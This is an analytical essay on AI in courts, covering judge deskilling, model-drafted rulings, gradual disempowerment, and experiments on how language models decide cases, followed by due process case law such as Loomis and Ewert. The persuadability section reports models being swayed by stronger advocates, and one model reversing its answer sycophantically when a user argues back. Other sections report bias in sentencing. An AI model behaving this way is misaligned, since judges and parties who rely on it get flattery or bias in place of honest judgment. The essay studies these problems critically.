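The best-known recent evidence that professionals may lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find adenomas without the software.

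The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline. It also covered a short period, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

The colonoscopy evidence is even weaker when applied to judges. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week, while a ruling can take hours of reading and argument. Many judges have also left drafting to clerks for decades, so a drafting tool may replace a skill they seldom use. Researchers can count the adenomas a doctor finds, but they have no comparable measure of correct rulings.

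In the experiment with Minnesota law students, by contrast, those who had used AI did better on a later task without it. But the experiment lasted for only a few tasks, so it provides little evidence about the effect of using AI every day for years.

Junior staff may lose more than judges by relying on these tools. A new research attorney learns to find the issues in a file by reading it and getting some of them wrong. If she always starts from a memo the tool drafted, she may become good at editing memos without learning to write one. The court might not notice until the tool was unavailable. It could find out earlier by having its attorneys handle some files without the tool each year and having experienced colleagues grade the memos without knowing who wrote them.

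### When machine-drafted rulings become training data and precedent

A signed ruling joins the case law that later judges consult and that later models can be trained on. Brazil already has the infrastructure to train models on its rulings. Its national database, CODEX, holds more than 337 million proceedings, including the full text of documents, and Ferrari and colleagues list model training among its uses. ChatJT's training data includes case law from every level of the labor courts. If judges sign drafts from these systems and the courts use the new rulings to train the next versions, those versions will learn partly from the output of earlier ones.

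Drafting tools could make one reading of the law more common without any judge deciding that it is better. Suppose courts have two acceptable ways to define a defective repair, and judges use the strict definition in 60 percent of rulings. A model that overuses the most common answer puts the strict definition in 80 percent of its drafts. If judges sign these drafts unchanged in half of all cases and decide the rest as before, the strict definition will appear in 70 percent of new rulings (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6). A model trained on those rulings may use it even more often.

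Sabra warns of "legal stasis," in which courts value consistency over adapting the law to new situations or correcting past injustices. The danger is greatest where the law is still developing. On settled questions, people largely want consistency from a trial court, and two customers with the same broken boiler should not get different rulings because they had different judges.

The legal system also has ways to interrupt the cycle. Trial court rulings in the United States generally do not bind other courts, so a tentative ruling in Los Angeles has little force as precedent. An appeals court can reject the strict definition in one decision, and every trial judge below it must then follow that decision. Developers could leave machine-drafted rulings out of the training data if courts labeled them. But the policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI has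 written an entire document, so most edited drafts would have no label.

A tool can influence precedent by affecting which cases a court hears. Michigan's top court uses Learned Hand when it reviews applications for permission to appeal. If a summary makes a new legal question look routine, the court may turn the case down and leave the question unanswered. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system called VICTOR in 2019 to flag appeals that might meet one of its conditions for review. Sabra writes that VICTOR arguably decides which cases are admissible, while Ferrari and colleagues report that a civil servant makes the final determination. Both could be right if the civil servant almost never disagrees with the system.

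### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. The economy, culture and the state have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. As AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one task after another, each replacement may make sense on its own, but institutions need people less and people lose the leverage their work gave them.

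The paper also argues that these losses would reinforce each other. People normally rely on the state to correct the economy, and on public debate to correct the state. If human influence weakens in all three at once, people cannot easily use one to correct another, and the loss might become permanent.

Ehrlich argues that judges supply conscience, by which he means the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a legitimate way to avoid it. Clerks and research attorneys can also object to such a result. If a court handed most of the work of judges, clerks and research attorneys to software, fewer people would be able to object. Sabra argues that judges who merely supervise AI tools would effectively pass their authority to the private companies that design the tools.

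However, the pressure to replace people is weaker in courts than in business. A firm that keeps expensive staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but a slow court keeps its jurisdiction. The pressure on courts comes from backlogs and budgets, and legislators can relieve it by paying for more judges. Klapper doubts that hiring could keep pace with the growth in filings he forecasts, but that forecast is unproven.

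Another objection is that convenience does not always lead to dependence, because institutions do reverse course. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings after less than two years. The Los Angeles contract will end unless somebody renews it, and Riverside has not committed to expanding. The influence of risk scores faded in Kentucky and Virginia, and most JudgeGPT users in Pakistan stopped using it.

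The comparison with risk scores is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge can ignore a score without losing much time, while one who gives up a drafting tool has to write the rulings herself or find someone else to do it. JudgeGPT is a better counterexample to dependence, because its users gradually stopped using it even though it could have saved them work. Some may have moved to commercial tools, however. Ferrari and colleagues describe a similar substitution in some courts that had older software for drafting decisions from previous rulings. As generative AI offered something better, these courts increasingly switched to it rather than going back to working without a drafting tool.

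None of these reversals involved a court that had already cut judges or legal staff because a drafting tool had taken over some of their work. They show that courts can withdraw early, when it is easy to do so, but they do not test what Kulveit and colleagues predict for later stages. Budgets and hiring records would be better evidence, for example if they showed that a court had left research attorney posts unfilled and given its AI tool as the reason.

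A court could keep its ability to stop using the tool by handling some cases without it. If it chose one case in ten at random, its staff would stay in practice. The court could also compare those cases with the rest to measure how much time the tool saves, which it needs to know before deciding that it can manage with fewer judges.

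## How language models perform when they decide cases

A court would need to know how well a language model judges before letting it decide cases rather than draft rulings for a judge. Accuracy is hard to measure because lawyers disagree about the right answer in many contested cases, so researchers often change one detail of a case, such as a precedent or the defendant's sex, and check whether the decision changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Most of these tests give the model a tidy account of the facts, so they don't cover problems such as misreading a receipt.

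Some judges have already asked language models legal questions. In one insurance case, a US federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping," according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judge found the answer helpful, though the issue did not determine the outcome. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) oppose this use and argue that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

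### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

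Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, they discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

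GPT-4o did the opposite. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. It decided much like 91 students at elite US law schools who had taken part in the same experiment, described in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. None of this worked. Even when the model mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

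This comparison includes few human judges, since dividing 31 among four versions leaves about eight for each. In a later experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. Sympathy may influence judges more in some kinds of cases than in others, or the earlier experiment may have exaggerated its effect.

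### Whether following precedent more strictly is better

People who want courts to treat like cases alike could see GPT-4o's behavior as an improvement. A defendant's likable manner should not change what the law requires, and the other side can't respond to a consideration the judge leaves out of her reasons.

Posner and Saran disagree. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, assumes that experienced judges are generally better at judging than law students. Posner made the same point in a lecture in April 2026, when he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On that assumption, a model that decides like a student lacks something that judges learn, such as recognizing when strictly following precedent would produce an unjust result.

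This argument assumes that judges depart from precedent because of good judgment. They may instead do so because of bad habits learned from experience, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two because nobody knows the correct outcome of the appeal. The experiment also does not prove that the judges ignored the law. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight.

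In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the individual case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts about sympathy, or a request to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

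Suppose the boiler firm's contract gives customers seven days to report a defect, and a customer reports hers on the eighth because she was in the hospital. A model told to apply the law would probably reject her complaint. If it were told to do justice, it might excuse her, but it might also excuse a customer who forgot. A judge could generally enforce the deadline and still look for a lawful exception for the woman in the hospital. If courts used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would decide many of these cases in advance.

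### Rules and standards

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have long surpassed it. Posner and his collaborators have since tested some of these, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's experiment. Participants in that experiment had to decide which state's law applied to the accident. Some had to use a rule, which fixes the answer in advance (like a speed limit), and others a standard, which calls for judgment (like a duty to drive with reasonable care).

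Lawyers usually expect rules to constrain judges more than standards do. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that they do, or that the law influenced the judges' decisions at all. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally prescribed result every time, under both the rule and the standard.

This is an advantage for questions with a settled answer. A person who loses because a judge misread a rule about jurisdiction is not helped by the judge being human. But the experiment counts any departure from the law as an error, and when the law sets a standard rather than a fixed rule, some departures may be legitimate uses of discretion. The experiment also covers only one narrow question in one case. Researchers published that case in 2022, so the models' training data may have included discussions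 of it.

The newer results suggest that formalism persisted as models improved. Posner attributes this to models learning from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which present decisions as the product of legal reasoning. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote opinions of this kind, even though the defendant's characteristics seem to have influenced their decisions. A model trained on those opinions would learn the precedents but not any role that sympathy played.

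### How the better advocate wins

In these experiments everyone received fixed materials, but in a real dispute each side tries to persuade the judge. A good judge listens to both sides and can change her mind, but she should not favor one because its lawyer is more skillful. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to persuasion.

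Researchers took 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as advocates, each writing arguments for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. They then gave a judge model the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and asked it to name the winner. They tested 20 judge configurations, most of which came from running the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The judges included large models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, and smaller ones from most of the same developers and from Mistral. The researchers ran 24,000 trials in total.

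Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half of its trials if the arguments make no difference. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other, the judge model's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the difference between the first advocate's win rate of 0.75 and an even 0.5. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and a score of 0.5 means the same one always won.

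Every judge configuration favored the stronger advocates to a statistically significant degree. On average across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of trials, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of trials against the weakest, a pairing that was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o.

A judge model might get a low score because it forms its own view of the case. But it might also get one because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks almost at random. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in some runs. They also asked each model to decide without any arguments and then gave it an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its first answer. The table shows some of the results.

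| Judge model | Wins for the stronger advocate in the most unequal pairing | Outcome changed when the order was swapped | Changed after an opposing argument in a fresh prompt | Changed after an opposing argument in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
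| DeepSeek V3.1, chat version | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*The last three columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro during the study.

GPT-5 nano has the lowest score in the first column, but this reflects inconsistency more than resistance to persuasion. Its answer changed in 58 percent of trials when the parties switched places, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and it accepted most one-sided arguments. The larger models from Google and OpenAI seem to have judged the cases more consistently. Still, swapping the order changed at least one outcome in nine for every model in the study, and no court could defend a ruling that depended on whose brief came first.

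Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept its conclusion when it received the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but changed it more than half the time when the same argument came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models pick up in training. This tendency could mislead a judge who uses a model for a second opinion, because if she argues with its answer, the model may adopt her view whether or not she is right.

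### Who gains from a persuadable judge

In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) argues that persuadable AI judges give a structural advantage to parties who can pay for the best advocates, whether human or AI. Suppose a debt collector fights 100 evenly balanced cases. If both sides had equally good advocates, it would win about 50. If it had the strongest advocate in the study and its opponents could afford only the weakest, it would win between 63 and 90, depending on which model the court used, even though its claims had no more merit.

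Human judges also respond to good lawyers, but the study did not include human judges, so nobody knows whether they do so more or less than models. Suttle acknowledges that finding out would require experiments on judges. The study also used deliberately hard cases. In a case with a clear answer, a weak advocate with the law on its side might still win.

Part of the stronger advocates' advantage may also be legitimate, since an advocate can win by raising a legal point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having an advocate model compete against itself, giving one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal content matters somewhat, but the differences were small and only one was statistically significant on its own.

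Cheap AI advocates might even reduce inequality. A customer who can't afford a lawyer could use the same model as the boiler firm, which might narrow the gap between their arguments. But a wealthy party that knew which model the court used could try hundreds of versions of its argument on that model and file the one that won most often, which it can't do with a human judge. Suttle and Lillis did not test this, but their results suggest it would be worth trying.

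### Consistency and bias in sentencing

Models can also respond to facts that should not affect a ruling. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from developers in several countries on Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They varied 65 such characteristics, with 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out cases in which the detail could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

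The researchers measured inconsistency and bias. Inconsistency is how often a model's decision changes, in any direction, when an irrelevant detail changes. Bias is a systematic shift, such as regularly giving women longer sentences than men for the same acts. To detect bias, the researchers compared versions of the same case, so differences between crimes could not explain the result.

Their third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the model's sentences with the human judges'. In one of their hypothetical examples, the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, but a model predicts 100 for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is off by 50 months for each sex. If it predicted 150 months for men and 200 for women, it would still be biased, and it would also be less accurate for women.

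Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models. Bias was strongest for demographic characteristics. Procedural details, such as facts about the court or the trial, produced slightly more bias than details of the crime. Neither larger models nor newer ones did better by a statistically significant margin.

In this study, the less consistent models were less biased, perhaps because random variation hides or dilutes a pattern. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately were more biased, possibly because those sentences contain human biases, which a model that imitates judges well will also imitate. A court that tries to avoid trouble by choosing the model that gives the steadiest answers or best matches past sentences might therefore choose a more biased one.

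These results and Posner and Saran's finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions can both be true, because a model can ignore an openly emotional appeal in one case and still give slightly different sentences to men and women over a thousand cases. A reader could not detect such a difference from a single judgment.

A much smaller test suggests that people are not necessarily fairer than models. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) described the same employment discrimination to five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. On average, the models awarded roughly one and a half to three times as much compensation when the employer was prestigious. In earlier research on people, the ratio was about three. The comparison is rough because each average came from only about ten answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million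 to $325 million.

### What counts as reasonable

Many legal questions are about whether somebody acted reasonably, and no document contains the answer. For example, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no law sets the number of minutes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, September 2026) compared how models and people answer such questions.

Researchers asked 500 people and 26 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to give numerical answers to 25 questions. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal, and how many data breaches a year a technology company may have. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model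 answered every question 20 times.

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers, which is impressive for such vague questions. But they varied much less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favor the government and corporations. Their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

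Judges tend to be older and more educated than the public too, so replacing them with a model might not change whose views count. Losing the variety among judges could matter more. If one judge thinks 12 hours' notice is reasonable and another thinks 48, a tenant and her landlord can argue about which is right, and an appeal court can choose. If a model always gives 24 hours, that number may become the rule without anyone arguing for it.

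The researchers call their findings suggestive and ask for more systematic work. They told the models to give a number without any reasoning, and they gave neither people nor models the details of a case. Details such as a tenant's sick child or a landlord's burst pipe might have changed the models' answers.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone further than these experiments. It runs private proceedings in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator, instead of a court, settle their dispute. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA announced a system for construction disputes between two parties who present their case only in writing, so nobody has to judge whether a live witness looks truthful.

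*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes software that reviews the submissions, extracts the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) calls the parties the first level of human oversight. A human arbitrator trained by the AAA then reviews the draft. The AAA's question-and-answer sheet (2025) describes the software's output as "a recommended award—not a final decision," so in the terms used earlier it is a draft ruling, not an automated order.

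At the AAA, the AI produces its output before the arbitrator reviews it, whereas in Shenzhen the judge decides first. Suttle quotes the AAA's chief technology officer, who described the idea as "to let the AI lead," with a human to "review and validate" the output. The arbitrator therefore faces the same pressure as a judge with a ready-made draft to accept it because doing so is convenient.

Both parties must opt in, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, and the dispute must have begun after November 3, 2025. A small builder who distrusts the system can refuse it, which a defendant in court usually could not do. Consent means less if the parties don't know how often the system is wrong or how often arbitrators change its drafts.

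The AAA's AI arbitrator had no record of real awards when it launched in November 2025. The AAA had advertised cost savings of at least 35 percent and time savings of 20 to 25 percent the month before, so these figures could not have come from cases completed under the new service. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, though the law firm expected the AAA to extend it to other kinds of cases later that year. The AI arbitrator shows that a major institution is willing to offer such a service, but it provides no evidence yet about the quality of its decisions.

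### When one system makes the same mistake everywhere

Using one system to decide many cases also creates a risk that an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose courts decide 10,000 cases a year, with 500 cases of each of 20 types. One type is repair disputes in which the customer says she paid part of the bill in cash and has a handwritten receipt.

If human judges each decide 5 percent of cases wrongly, independently of one another, they make about 25 mistakes in each type of case. A single system deciding every case might make no mistakes in 19 of the types but always treat a handwritten receipt as worthless.

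| | Independent judges | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings in total | About 500 | 500 |
| Wrong rulings in cash-payment cases | About 25 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Wrong rulings in each other type | About 25 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Types with conflicting rulings | Probably all 20 | None |

The judges and the system both have an error rate of 5 percent. A customer who loses before one of the judges can point to about 475 similar cases in which the court accepted a receipt. Her lawyer will tell her she has good grounds for appeal, and the conflicting rulings give a higher court a reason to step in. If the system decides her case, the lawyer finds 500 identical rulings and may advise her to give up, because they look like settled law.

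The system's mistakes also all harm customers, whereas judges who err independently may sometimes accept a forged receipt and sometimes reject a real one. If each of the 500 customers really paid $500 in cash, the system's rulings transfer $250,000 from them to repair firms.

A shared error is easier to correct once found, because changing one instruction may fix every future case. It can also be easier to find. An auditor who carefully rechecked one case of each of the 20 types would be certain to come across the faulty type. The same audit of the human judges would find one mistake on average and would have a 36 percent chance of finding none (0.95²⁰). But the auditor has to know which types to check, and people may not think of "handwritten receipts" as a type until the error is found.

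The example exaggerates the contrast. Judges share training, precedents and prejudices, so their errors are not fully independent. Models don't always give the same answer. When Suttle and Lillis gave their judge models only the facts and the legal question, the models chose their more common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time. Still, Katz and Zamir found far less variability among models than among people, so one system's errors are likely to be more alike than a group of judges' errors.

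Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes. Patel and colleagues cite research in which models from different developers gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, perhaps because they learn from overlapping data in similar ways. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 40 models vote on 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. On a scale from liberal to conservative, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A political lean is not necessarily an error, and the models were playing a role from short descriptions. But a court that used a second model to check the first could mistake a shared lean for independent confirmation.

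Human review can restore the conflicts between rulings, provided that judges open the files. If they reviewed all 500 cash-payment drafts and corrected the mistake in 70 percent of them, 350 customers would get credit for their payment and 150 would not, and those 150 could point to the difference on appeal. If the judges opened only one file in 50, at most 10 rulings would be correct and at least 490 would be wrong. Software that warns judges when they depart from similar cases, which some Chinese courts use in sentencing, would then flag the correct rulings.

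## Due process: notice, reasons, challenge and a human judge

A court can decide a case correctly and still treat a party unfairly, for example by relying on evidence she never saw. American law calls the protection against this due process. In Europe it comes under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, writes that this right includes an independent and impartial tribunal, a hearing within a reasonable time, equality between the parties and a reasoned judgment.

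When a court uses software, a party can reasonably demand to know that the court used it, to receive the real reasons for the decision, to challenge the software's inputs and method, and to have a human hear her case. Meeting these demands also helps courts find errors, because the losing party often knows best what the court has overlooked.

### Knowing that the court used software

How much a party learns depends on the system. A German payment order states that the court has not checked the claim. A sentencing report can show a risk score to both sides, but in Kentucky a pretrial officer gave the judge the risk level over the phone. A draft ruling may leave no trace, and the courts in Los Angeles and Riverside refused to say whether litigants knew about their tests.

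Some judges have voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. Gentile reports that in January 2023 a Colombian judge included his exchange with ChatGPT in a ruling on a child's right to health. Anyone who wanted to appeal could read what he had asked and compare the answers with his reasoning.

A party can check a precedent cited in the published ruling, but she can't see that a software summary left out her receipt. That is a reason to give notice of software even though judges do not normally disclose which clerk wrote a memo or which database they searched. A general statement that "this court may use AI" would not help her. The boiler customer would benefit much more from receiving the software's timeline of the file before the judge rules. She would notice within a minute that her $500 payment was missing, and the judge would not have to spend time finding the error. A court could share a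 timeline or a list of issues without revealing its deliberations, though it could not share a draft ruling so easily.

### Whether reasons written by a model are the court's reasons

A court gives reasons to justify the result and to tell the parties why the judge reached it. A language model can write a good justification, but only the judge can know whether it gives the actual reasons for the decision.

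Suppose the judge in the boiler case reads the file and disbelieves the customer because her story changed between two letters. The judge asks a model for reasons, and it writes that the receipt is unconvincing because it has no date. The judge finds this plausible and signs. The customer then appeals and proves when the firm wrote the receipt, but she never gets to explain why her story changed, because she does not know that this decided her case. The appeal court could also review the written reason without discovering the judge's actual reason.

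Judges who write their own reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions, as those in the war crimes experiment seem to have done. The problem therefore predates models, but having a model write the reasons also removes a safeguard, because the judge no longer has to put her reasons into words.

Stated reasons can reasonably be treated as the judge's own, whoever wrote them, if finding them unsound would have changed her decision. They fail this test if she would have kept the result and asked the model for other reasons. An outsider can't apply the test to a signed ruling, but a court can make it easier to pass by adapting Tennessee's rule for proposed orders. The judge would record her grounds before using the model, then adopt or delete any new ground in the model's draft.

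Well-written reasons could also hide from the public how a decision was actually made. A 2026 article by Henning and Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, is about how giving reasons makes public decisions by AI seem fairer. If people respond to being given reasons without knowing where those reasons came from, a court could gain their approval with reasons that played no part in its decision.

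### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on challenging a risk score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offenses, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three but let the judge consider them at sentencing.

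The sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless argued that the scores were relevant to the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

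Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company, then called Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court held that a death sentence violated due process because it rested partly on information the defense had not seen. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence made the score unreliable.

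This gave Loomis some protection against wrong inputs but very little against a bad method. If his number of arrests had been wrong, his lawyer could have corrected it, but she would not have known whether the error affected his score. She also could not have argued that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

The secrecy also kept both sides from establishing how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court accepted the use of sex anyway because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. The court noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have required a different analysis.

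The court agreed that a sentence determined by a group score would raise due process problems. It upheld the use of COMPAS as one factor among several, with limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

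The court further required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to state these limits and give five written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
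- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its designers intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court ruled against Loomis. It concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight," and the judge had said after the sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

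### Why warnings may change little

Loomis's own sentencing shows the weakness of this remedy. His report already contained a warning against using the scores to decide on prison, and the judge still mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The new cautions give a judge more information but no guidance on using it. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether to treat a black defendant's score of 8 as a 7, a 5 or no evidence at all. The research on warnings about AI described earlier also gives mixed results. Comparing Wisconsin sentences before and after July 2016 could show whether these warnings had any effect.

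Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction fails in close cases. Suppose a judge weighs everything else and is exactly undecided between probation and prison, and a high score then leads her to choose prison. She has considered the score as one factor among many, but it has also determined the result. If the rule forbids this, a score can only confirm what the judge has already decided, and if the rule allows it, the score determines the sentence in the cases where it matters most.

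An appeal court also has to take the judge's word for whether the score affected the sentence. She may sincerely say that she would have imposed the same sentence without it, but people have limited insight into what influenced them, and she has an interest in defending her decision.

Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine. She also criticized her own court for refusing Northpointe's request to file a brief about COMPAS, even though the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. She cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that finding holds up, courts could avoid much of the secrecy problem by choosing an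 open formula, without losing accuracy.

### Ewert v. Canada and testing across groups

Two years after *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Canada faulted the country's prison service for the lack of research on risk assessment tools it used. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, had challenged five tools that the service used to assess his risk of reoffending (Human Rights Law Centre, *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools*, 2018). The scores could affect his security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

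Researchers had developed and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. According to the Yellowhead Institute (2018), the prison service said in 2005 that it would do this research but never completed it. In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders was accurate.

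Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him or about Indigenous people in general. This matters because the prison service has the data and money to run a validation study and a prisoner doesn't. Wisconsin's COMPAS scores also lacked local validation in 2016, but the court there made the judge responsible for taking that into account.

The decision is narrower than this contrast suggests. It rests on a Canadian prison statute rather than a general right to due process, and the remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law. It also leaves open what standard a tool must meet. A score could predict equally well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners and still wrongly label more of the Indigenous prisoners high-risk, for reasons that emerged in the COMPAS dispute.

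### Explaining a result when the method is secret

The EU's top court has a way to deal with trade secrets that the Wisconsin court did not use. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not tell her enough about how the check worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved," and an Austrian court asked the EU court what this required in practice.

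In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form she can understand, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports. She is not necessarily entitled to see the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then assesses the claim, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

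A comparable rule in Wisconsin would have let a judge examine the COMPAS formula in private. Loomis might not have seen the weights, but someone other than the company would have checked whether they supported his score.

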